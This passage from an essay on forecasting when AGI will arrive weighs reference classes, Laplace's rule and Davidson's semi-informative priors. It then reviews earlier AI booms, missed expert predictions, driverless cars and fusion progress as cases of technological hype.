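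His main complaint is that people give the other methods undeserved credit because reference classes have a good reputation. The evidence from tournaments supports looking up how often similar events happened, but not raising an estimate by some intuitive amount because people in the field are probably biased. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class at all. He also agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that much of what people call reference class forecasting is only analogy, since a proper reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance.

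By this classification, most of the appeals to past hype in the 2022 tournament were not reference class forecasting. Teams that advised skepticism about expert forecasts were correcting for a suspected bias, and those that mentioned earlier waves of AI were drawing an analogy. Both practices are reasonable, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments are not evidence for either.

Some readers who agreed with much of Kokotajlo's essay still criticized it. One reviewer thought that many items on his list were legitimate uses of "outside view", and that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone proposing to ban those words. The reviewer had also found that "taboo the outside view" became a slogan that made conversations worse, and thought it would have been enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. He said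 the disagreement was largely about what happens in practice, and that a poll of the community could help settle it.

Another reviewer kept using both terms to mark a difference that seems real. Arguments on the outside list are based on patterns in what has happened, while those on the inside list are based on mechanisms. This reviewer doesn't take the label to mean that an argument is better or has scientific support. That is probably the most useful way to keep the terms. "AI has disappointed before" is an argument from a pattern, while "current methods can't learn from so little data" is an argument from a mechanism, and answering them requires quite different evidence.

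### Weighing two classes

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to pick one. Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive by a certain date, and AI might turn out to belong either with the overhyped technologies or with those that delivered. Let w be the probability that it belongs with the overhyped ones. Then the chance of AGI by that date is

P = w × p(overhyped) + (1 − w) × p(delivered)

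where p(overhyped) is the chance of arrival by that date if AI is one of the overhyped technologies, and p(delivered) is the chance if it is one of the others. Take w = 0.9, p(overhyped) = 2 percent and p(delivered) = 40 percent, all invented to show the mechanics. The sum is 1.8 + 4, or 5.8 percent.

About two thirds of the total comes from the class that the forecaster considers unlikely. Halving p(overhyped) from 2 to 1 percent would only lower the forecast to 4.9 percent, while lowering w from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise it to 9.6 percent. A sceptic therefore needs to defend the 90 percent weight, because showing how badly fusion and nanotechnology did only supports a low p(overhyped), the number that matters least.

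Choosing w can reintroduce selection by outcome. If "overhyped" just means "failed to deliver", then w is the probability that AI will fail to deliver, and the forecaster has assumed the conclusion. To avoid this, the forecaster has to take w from a class defined beforehand. In the imaginary class of a hundred technologies, 60 disappointed, so w would be 0.6 and the forecast would be 17.2 percent, three times as high as before.

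The forecaster can then update w on what is known about AI. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. With w at 0.9, the odds that AI belongs with the technologies that delivered are 1 to 9. Suppose some piece of evidence, such as paying customers, is five times as probable for a technology that will deliver as for an overhyped one. Its likelihood ratio is then 5, and the odds become 5 to 9. That means a 36 percent chance that AI belongs with the technologies that delivered, and the forecast rises to 15.6 percent. Weaker evidence does much less:

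| Likelihood ratio for "delivered" | Chance that AI belongs with the technologies that delivered | Chance of AGI by the date |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 10% | 5.8% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 36% | 15.6% |
| 100 | 92% | 36.9% |

Two people who accept the same base rates and look at the same AI system can still disagree about how surprising that system would be if AI were overhyped, and this can make one person's forecast twice the other's. The size of the likelihood ratio for deep learning is a separate dispute.

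A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios when the pieces of evidence are independent, so four independent findings with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 5. But evidence about AI is seldom independent. If one new model gets high scores on ten benchmarks, a forecaster who multiplies ten ratios is mostly counting a single improvement ten times.

The forecast in this example can't go above 40 percent, however strong the evidence that AI will eventually deliver, because even technologies that deliver often do so after the forecast date. Justifying a higher forecast requires evidence about speed, which means looking at how AI itself is progressing.

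### Laplace's rule and the years without AGI

The mixture takes two probabilities of arrival as inputs. In his report, Davidson tries to derive one of them from very little information. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how much time, labour and computing power has gone into the field, and that AGI has not been built. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is, at the start of 2021, that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

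He starts with a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace initially treated every possible daily chance of sunrise as equally likely, and calculated the probability of sunrise tomorrow as (N + 1)/(N + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance in the next sixteen.

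Davidson thinks this is much too high because, before any evidence comes in, the rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures in 1956. He therefore replaces the 50 percent with a lower first-year chance, p, which he chooses by looking at other technologies. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting estimate that uses a little background knowledge but not the details of AI research.

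In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(n + 1/p). The chance of another failure is therefore (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + 1/p). To find the chance of failing for m more years in a row, multiply m of these fractions together, with n going up by one each time. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of no AGI in m more years = (n + 1/p − 1)/(n + m + 1/p − 1)

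With p = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 363/379, or 95.8 percent, so the chance of success is about 4.2 percent.

Davidson settles on 1/300 after considering four reference classes. The last column below applies the formula to each class.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, and no lower than 1/3000; 1/50 if optimistic | 4.2%, and no lower than 0.5%; 12% if optimistic |
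| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% |

He considers ambitious but feasible technologies the most relevant class and mathematical conjectures the least relevant, although they have the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

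Davidson's use of technologies under development in 2020 partly answers an objection that a commenter made on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. The commenter pointed out that the same prior should also work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had already recognized that if every such project got a high first-year chance, the method would predict too many transformative inventions each decade. He therefore uses this class to cap that chance for AGI, though he puts little trust in the exact cap.

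Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. These were ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the gap between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson isn't sure what first-year chances these would give. His report doesn't directly test the past-hype argument, because none of his four classes is made up of technologies chosen for their promoters' bold promises.

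The estimate also depends on the start date. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, adds thousands of failed years and lowers the estimate from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent if every year counts equally. Davidson also weights the years by technological progress, because a year of ancient history contained far less of it than a year today, and the estimate then falls only to 3.1 percent.

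He also tries counting effort instead of years. If each 1 percent increase in the total work done by AI researchers is one attempt, his central estimate for 2036 rises to 8 percent. If he counts increases in the computing power used to build the largest systems, it rises to 15 percent. Both inputs were growing fast, so the following sixteen years would contain unusually many attempts. He combines these versions, allows a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at a probability of about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100.

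Davidson's estimate of 20 percent by 2100 is far below the superforecasters' median of about 75 percent in the 2022 tournament. The two forecasts used different milestones, but that can't explain much of a gap this wide. The superforecasters must have relied heavily on evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, such as the progress AI had already made.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, explains that the model treats the development of AGI as a sequence of trials, rather like repeated draws in a lottery. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and called the approach useless.

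The commenter is right that research builds on itself, and that nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the models gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of his own. This is because someone who doesn't know how many steps are left has to allow for the possibility that only one remains. That is a fair defence of the formula as a rough starting point, but it doesn't justify the choice of 1/300, which depends on the reference classes.

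### Missed predictions and failed years

Davidson's formula also implies that the years of failure should count for little on their own. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI within the next sixteen years is 5.1 percent in 1956 and 4.2 percent after 64 years of failure. The drop is small because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns very little from its absence after 64 years. Davidson concludes that, within his framework, a forecast much below 5 percent by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried to build AGI, that it would be extremely hard.

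During the 64 years in which AI researchers failed to build AGI, some of them announced that it was coming. Those announcements count as evidence about the researchers who made them.

Suppose a researcher predicts AGI within twenty years, and twenty years pass without it. A forecaster who trusted the researcher now has a reason to trust the next prediction less, and perhaps to trust similar people less. If the original prediction raised the forecaster's own estimate, the forecaster should undo that increase. But those twenty years are already counted among the 64 years without AGI. They would have been counted even if the researcher had predicted nothing, and the prediction didn't make AGI harder to build.

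A forecaster can easily count the same failed years twice by accident. Suppose ten researchers each made a twenty-year prediction, all ten were wrong, and a forecaster adds 200 failed years to the 64. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the estimate for 2036 falls by more than half, from 8.9 percent to 4.2 percent, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AGI. If a hundred researchers had made the same mistake, the estimate would fall below 1 percent.

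The mixture formula can lead to a subtler version of the same error. A forecaster may set w at 0.9 because AI has disappointed so often, and then choose a low p(delivered) because AI has gone so long without success. This counts the same decades of failure twice. A missed prediction can still add new evidence if it came with reasons that people could test. When a researcher says that a method will lead to AGI, and the method runs into a limit that nobody foresaw, the forecaster learns about the difficulty of the problem as well as the researcher's reliability. The limit is the new evidence, and the forecaster should ask whether today's methods share it.

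## Earlier booms in artificial intelligence

Earlier waves of AI are the reference class closest to AGI, and the one that forecasters in the 2022 tournament cited most. Three waves came before language models. The first began in the 1950s and faded in the early 1970s, the second centered on expert systems in the 1980s, and the third centered on driverless cars in the 2010s. The first was the only one in which leading researchers publicly expected machines to match people within a few decades.

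### The founders' forecasts

Artificial intelligence took its name from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for ten men and two months to study how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer. The proposal promised less than its reputation suggests and gave no date for a thinking machine.

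The Dartmouth summer conference was a disappointment. McCarthy (1987) recalls in *The Dartmouth Conference* that the organisers asked for $15,000 and got half, that most guests made short visits that only partly overlapped, and that there was no real joint work. The only results from programs came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's theorem prover for logic and Arthur Samuel's work on a program that learned to play checkers. A geometry prover and the programming language Lisp grew out of the meeting over the next three years.

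The bolder forecasts came afterwards. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources for many of them:

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good, mathematician | A "really useful artificial brain" in roughly 13 to 30 years | None by 1989 |
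| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | None had when Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines take over science and improve themselves, around 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, give or take 10 years | Missed |

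Good moved his central date for the machine from 1979 to 1994 in the eleven years between his first forecast and his last, so his last forecast implied a longer wait than his first.

One of the most quoted forecasts is weaker evidence of hype than some others. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, because of comparative advantage. This only partly excuses Simon, because comparative advantage concerns which jobs it pays to give to machines, and he still predicted that machines would be technically able to do them all.

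*Life* magazine also quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher interviewed for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A forecaster should leave the 1970 quotation out of the count but can include the 1967 forecast, which Minsky wrote himself.

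### Why the first boom ended

The early programs proved theorems, played board games and solved small puzzles. Some researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. This belief proved wrong, because the computer that eventually beat the world champion, thirty years later than forecast, could only play chess.

The methods also scaled badly. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means considering 1.5 million sequences, and looking four moves ahead more than 2 trillion. Most real problems have far more options at each step than chess. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of sequences the combinatorial explosion, and it was a central criticism in the report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for the British government in 1973.

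Funding was already getting scarcer by then. In 1966 an advisory committee had found no usable machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Britain responded to Lighthill's report by ending support for AI research in all but two universities, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its spending at about the same time. Histories usually call this the first AI winter. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", so the dates of the winters are disputable.

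### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The second boom started with the commercial success of expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have drawn from human specialists, such as "if the customer orders this processor, add that cable". One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain answered with programmes of their own.

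Most of the promises made during the expert systems boom were about business software. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The past-hype argument also assumes that insiders exaggerate their own field's prospects, but some senior researchers warned against the hype. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott said he feared that inflated expectations would end in an "AI Winter".

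An expert system could apply only the rules that someone had written for it, so it failed on cases that nobody had foreseen, and each new rule made the rest harder to maintain. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working parallel computers for logic programming, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. The 1980s boom is a good precedent for AI earning less than investors hope, but it offers little evidence about missed dates for AGI because almost nobody had set one.

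### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts don't belong to any of the three booms, but they form the longest list that anyone has graded. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine volunteers graded 172 predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book, and that a second group of volunteers graded them separately. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions about 2019, and the technology news site Slashdot reported the results.

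| Forecast year | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil graded himself and counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 86 percent. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7 percent correct. The lists differ, but much of the gap comes from decisions about what to count. For instance, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as two predictions gets one miss and one easy hit. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the forecasts he published on 1 January 2018 easier to check by giving a date before which something would not happen, a date by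 which it would, or both.

Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on a habit of assuming exponential growth almost everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, when the worldwide figure was about 0.3 years. Because the misses share a cause, a forecaster who counts them as dozens of independent failures will overstate the case against him. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil expected too much of hardware and biology but did much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. If so, his overall score probably understates the accuracy of his predictions about AI.

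### Were the famous forecasts typical?

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of human-level AI clustered 16 to 25 years after the date they were made. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of dates, which fitted earlier research showing that expert judgment is poor when feedback is slow or missing. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of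 the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, so the data did not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had made their predictions rather than who they were. Kurzweil and Good were each counted as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and in 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had gathered the data, added a warning to the paper. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession instead, 54 percent of those from researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 percent of those from other AI researchers. Both groups'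 predictions cluster somewhat, but the AGI researchers were clearly more optimistic.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person each predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year ones, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. So if people keep making the same mix of predictions, the failed ones should have shorter timelines than predictions in general. If the timelines are similar, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the mix has probably changed.

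AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after the removal of duplicates, survey results and some other entries. All six predictions from before 1980 have a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)^6, or 1.6 percent, so the field's founders probably were unusually optimistic. Public statements also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People who volunteer a date are more likely to have an exciting one, and a forecaster who collects famous promises will mostly get them from such people.

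A forecast that always puts AGI about twenty years away is not necessarily biased. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3 percent chance each year will always have a median date about 23 years ahead. But at that rate, the probability of getting from 1956 to 2022 without AGI would have been only 13 percent. A forecaster who started with 3 percent should have lowered it by now, unless something about the field had changed.

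Muehlhauser doubts that the collected predictions are representative. About 70 percent of the 65 come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He puts more emphasis on how much people disagreed at the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that. MIRI says these experts did fairly well, since the most common answer was "more than 50 years". That is generous, because a majority gave one of the other two answers, both of which had proved too early by 2022. The survey also came after the first disappointments, so experts may have been more optimistic in 1960.

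There were also sceptics in the early 1960s. One was John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy told him that his general picture of computers was "almost completely false", but Pierce wasn't persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet on what machines would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique that Muehlhauser finds largely correct.

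Muehlhauser guesses that with under 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have shared the enthusiasm of the time. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knows how things turned out. Peter McCluskey, by contrast, complained that the sceptics in the 2022 tournament were the ones who hadn't looked closely. Closer study can evidently move a forecaster in either direction.

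### Driverless cars

The driverless-car boom also began with successful demonstrations. No vehicle finished DARPA's desert race in 2004, but five completed a similar 132-mile course the following year. By 2010 Google was testing its cars on public roads.

Companies then began to set dates for putting driverless cars into service. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. General Motors aimed for a large-scale service in 2019. Elon Musk also promised self-driving Teslas by specific dates.

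The sceptics in the 2023 debate blamed the delay on the long tail of rare situations, and road deaths show how long that tail is. American roads see a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives a given distance without a death, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about three deaths per that distance. A fleet would therefore have to drive nearly 300 million miles without killing anyone to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A faultless demonstration over a thousand miles is almost no evidence either way. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reached 100 million miles without a human driver only in 2025.

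Many companies abandoned their driverless-car projects. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024. A forecaster in the last weeks of the 2022 tournament could have cited Argo AI's closure that month as evidence that driverless cars had been a disappointment.

Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several large American cities. This was about a thousandth of Uber's worldwide volume, so driverless cars were in commercial use but had not yet changed how most people travel. Waymo has since expanded to other cities.

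Whether driverless cars count as a failure depends on the forecast. Zimmer's was badly wrong. Ford's was wrong about Ford, but another company was running a roughly similar service in three large cities by the end of 2024. That took eight years instead of the promised five, or 1.6 times as long, while Simon's chess champion took four times as long as predicted. Driverless cars now look like a technology that arrived late and has had small effects so far, so any list that classed them as a failure in 2022 needs correcting. The same could happen with other technologies listed as disappointments if their developers are still working on them.

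### Three booms in one field

Three cases establish little, as Laplace's rule shows. If all three booms count as failures, the rule puts the chance that the next one will deliver what was promised at (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 percent. If driverless cars count as a success, the chance is 40 percent. If only the first boom counts, because only its leaders promised human-level AI, there has been one failure in one attempt and the chance is 33 percent. A forecaster could defend any of these counts, and the highest estimate is twice the lowest. None of them is a serious forecast for AGI, and Davidson's objection that the rule's initial probability is too high also applies.

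The booms aren't independent either. They share a research field, some of the same people and an important funder, DARPA. A single obstacle, perhaps a lack of computing power, could account for much of what went wrong. In 1955 McCarthy and his co-authors thought the main difficulty was writing good programs rather than a lack of machine capacity. Six years later Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match people in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. If slow hardware held back every boom, the failures should count as little more than one failure, and the obstacle has been shrinking ever since.

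The other possible explanation is the "first-step fallacy", a term from a 1982 *Fortune* article, in which people get a simple program working and assume that they can extend it into a truly intelligent machine. Faster computers don't prevent this mistake, and researchers can repeat it in any decade. Chess supports the hardware explanation, since the computer that won in 1997 did so largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. The first-step fallacy better fits the history of self-driving cars, which could handle ordinary roads years before anyone could safely remove the driver.

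## Fusion, nanotechnology and blockchain

AI has had few booms, and a single obstacle may explain most of what went wrong in them. Fusion power, nanotechnology and blockchain are more independent cases, because different people worked on them for different reasons. But their records have very little in common. If all three had failed in the same way, a forecaster could have learned something about technological promises in general.

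### Fusion and the promise of 1955

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". The think tank Gateway House quotes him as expecting this to solve the world's energy problems forever. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported the speech as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

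According to Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next conference asked Bhabha how much longer fusion would take, and he answered "twenty minus two". He kept to his original date, which makes his forecast easy to check. In 1975 no machine was close to producing electricity from fusion.

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) made a more careful forecast. It described five levels of effort, called "Logics", and gave a rough date for a demonstration power plant under each except the lowest.

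| Plan | Effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at a steady level | Perhaps never |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Logic III, the reference case | Aggressive | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

They estimated the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The slower Logic II plan would have cost $16.2 billion, slightly more than the reference case, because the laboratories would have had to pay their staff for longer.

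In 1980 Congress set a goal of building a demonstration fusion plant around the turn of the century, but it never provided the money. Oil prices fell, and the Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the need for fusion had become less urgent. Spending fell in real terms, and the American programme ended up closest to Logic I.

Fusion's defenders often cite this plan to argue that the field was short of money, not late. The plan's forecast was conditional on funding that never came, so it didn't fail. But lack of money doesn't explain every delay. Congress did fund the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, the first machine meant to burn real fusion fuel. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982 and didn't burn that fuel until the end of 1993.

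Anyone predicting in 1976 when fusion power would arrive also had to predict how much funding it would get. Congress's auditors were more accurate than most forecasters. GAO (1979) advised members of Congress not to rely on fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems, and said that nobody knew when it might become commercially viable.

### The triple product

Fusion differs from most disappointing technologies in how well researchers measured their progress. The fuel is usually a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It has to be hot, because nuclei repel each other and only fast ones get close enough to fuse, and dense, so that they meet often. It also has to keep its heat long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it.

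In 1955 John Lawson, who worked on Britain's secret fusion programme, calculated how much of each a useful reactor needs. Suppose the fuel has n nuclei per cubic metre, in equal parts deuterium and tritium, at temperature T. The reactions heat it at a rate of n²⟨σv⟩ε/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and ε is the energy that each reaction leaves behind in the fuel. Leaving radiation aside, the fuel loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Here τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the fuel would take to cool if the heating stopped. For the reactions to keep the fuel hot without outside help, the gain has to match the loss:

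nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩ε)

Multiplying both sides by T puts the triple product, density × temperature × confinement time, on the left. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side hardly changes. Researchers can therefore use one number to see how far they still have to go.

*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) collected the published results of decades of experiments, and an update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), added newer ones. The table gives some of their values for tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the fuel in magnetic fields, in units of 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³. One kiloelectronvolt (keV) corresponds to a temperature of about 12 million degrees.

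| Year | Machine | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.02 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 120 |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 790 |
| 2021 | JET | 220 |
| 2023 | JET | 140 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, international | 7,400 |

Between 1969 and 1995, fusion's triple product rose about 40,000-fold. It doubled every 1.7 years, a little faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The growth then stopped, and thirty years later no tokamak had beaten TFTR's figure.

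The projected value for ITER is a little over nine times the TFTR record. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected a machine to reach that value by about 2001. If ITER works, it will get there in 2039 on the current schedule. This is the best warning I know of against extrapolating a technical measure, because the trend was long, steady and based on sound physics.

The trend stopped mainly because of the next machine's size. A larger volume of fuel holds its heat longer, so the obvious way to improve on TFTR and JET was to build a much bigger machine, and no country wanted to pay for it alone. The partners in ITER signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to switch the machine on in 2016. They later moved this to 2025, and in 2024 they postponed the start of research to 2034 and the use of real fuel to 2039. The cost has passed €20 billion. ITER will not generate electricity.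 It is designed to show that a plasma can release ten times the power used to heat it.

In JET's last campaigns, the team was practising long pulses for ITER and, as Wurzel and Hsu point out, wasn't trying for the record. The falling numbers therefore don't show that physicists had become worse at running a tokamak. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in one experiment, more than any fusion machine before it.

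The triple product is also an imperfect guide to what people want from fusion. TFTR set its record with extremely hot fuel, but that experiment produced fusion power equal to only 16 percent of the power used for heating. JET reached 63 percent in 1997 without setting a triple product record. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain of any kind as one of three equally important requirements. The other two are that a power plant be cheap and reliable enough to compete, and that the public accept it.

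### Gain at the target and electricity for the grid

The first experiment to release more fusion energy than it received used lasers instead of magnets. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, and the X-rays inside it crush a capsule of fuel. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), the goal since NIF opened in 2009 had been a target gain (fusion energy divided by laser energy) above one. The laboratory had hoped to reach that goal by 2012 but did not succeed until 5 December 2022, when about 2 megajoules of laser light produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5.

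Progress since then has been quick but uneven. Wurzel and Hsu list eight shots with a gain above one by April 2025. In order of date, the gains were 1.5, 1.9, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.1. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026), the last shot produced 8.6 megajoules from an input of 2.08. The laboratory credits a better target and laser pulse.

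The gain of four compares the fusion energy only with the laser light that reached the target, not with the electricity used to run the laser. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) puts that electricity at about 300 megajoules per shot, and Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* puts it at about 400. The record shot released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours, as heat. A turbine turns perhaps 40 percent of heat into electricity, so the shot could have yielded about 3.4 megajoules of electricity, roughly 1 percent of what the laser used.

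The same calculation shows what a plant would need:

electricity out ÷ electricity in = target gain × laser efficiency × turbine efficiency

NIF's laser is about 0.5 percent efficient, so even with a 40 percent efficient turbine, it would need a gain of 500 to break even. A modern laser could be far more efficient. At 10 percent, it would break even at a gain of 25, and a gain of 100 would then leave three quarters of the electricity for sale. Wurzel and Hsu likewise think practical laser fusion probably needs a gain of about 100, and magnetic fusion about 20. The plant would also need targets that cost very little and would have to fire several times a second, all day, while NIF fires about once a day.

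NIF's main purpose is to supply data for maintaining American nuclear weapons without testing them, so none of this is a failure by its own standards. Omar Hurricane, the chief scientist of its fusion programme, told Physics World that it was not designed to demonstrate practical energy.

### Where fusion stands in 2026

NIF's director reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) that debris had damaged the optics, so his team had temporarily cut the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. With enough funding, an upgrade will start operating in 2032, and he expects it to give yields above 30 megajoules.

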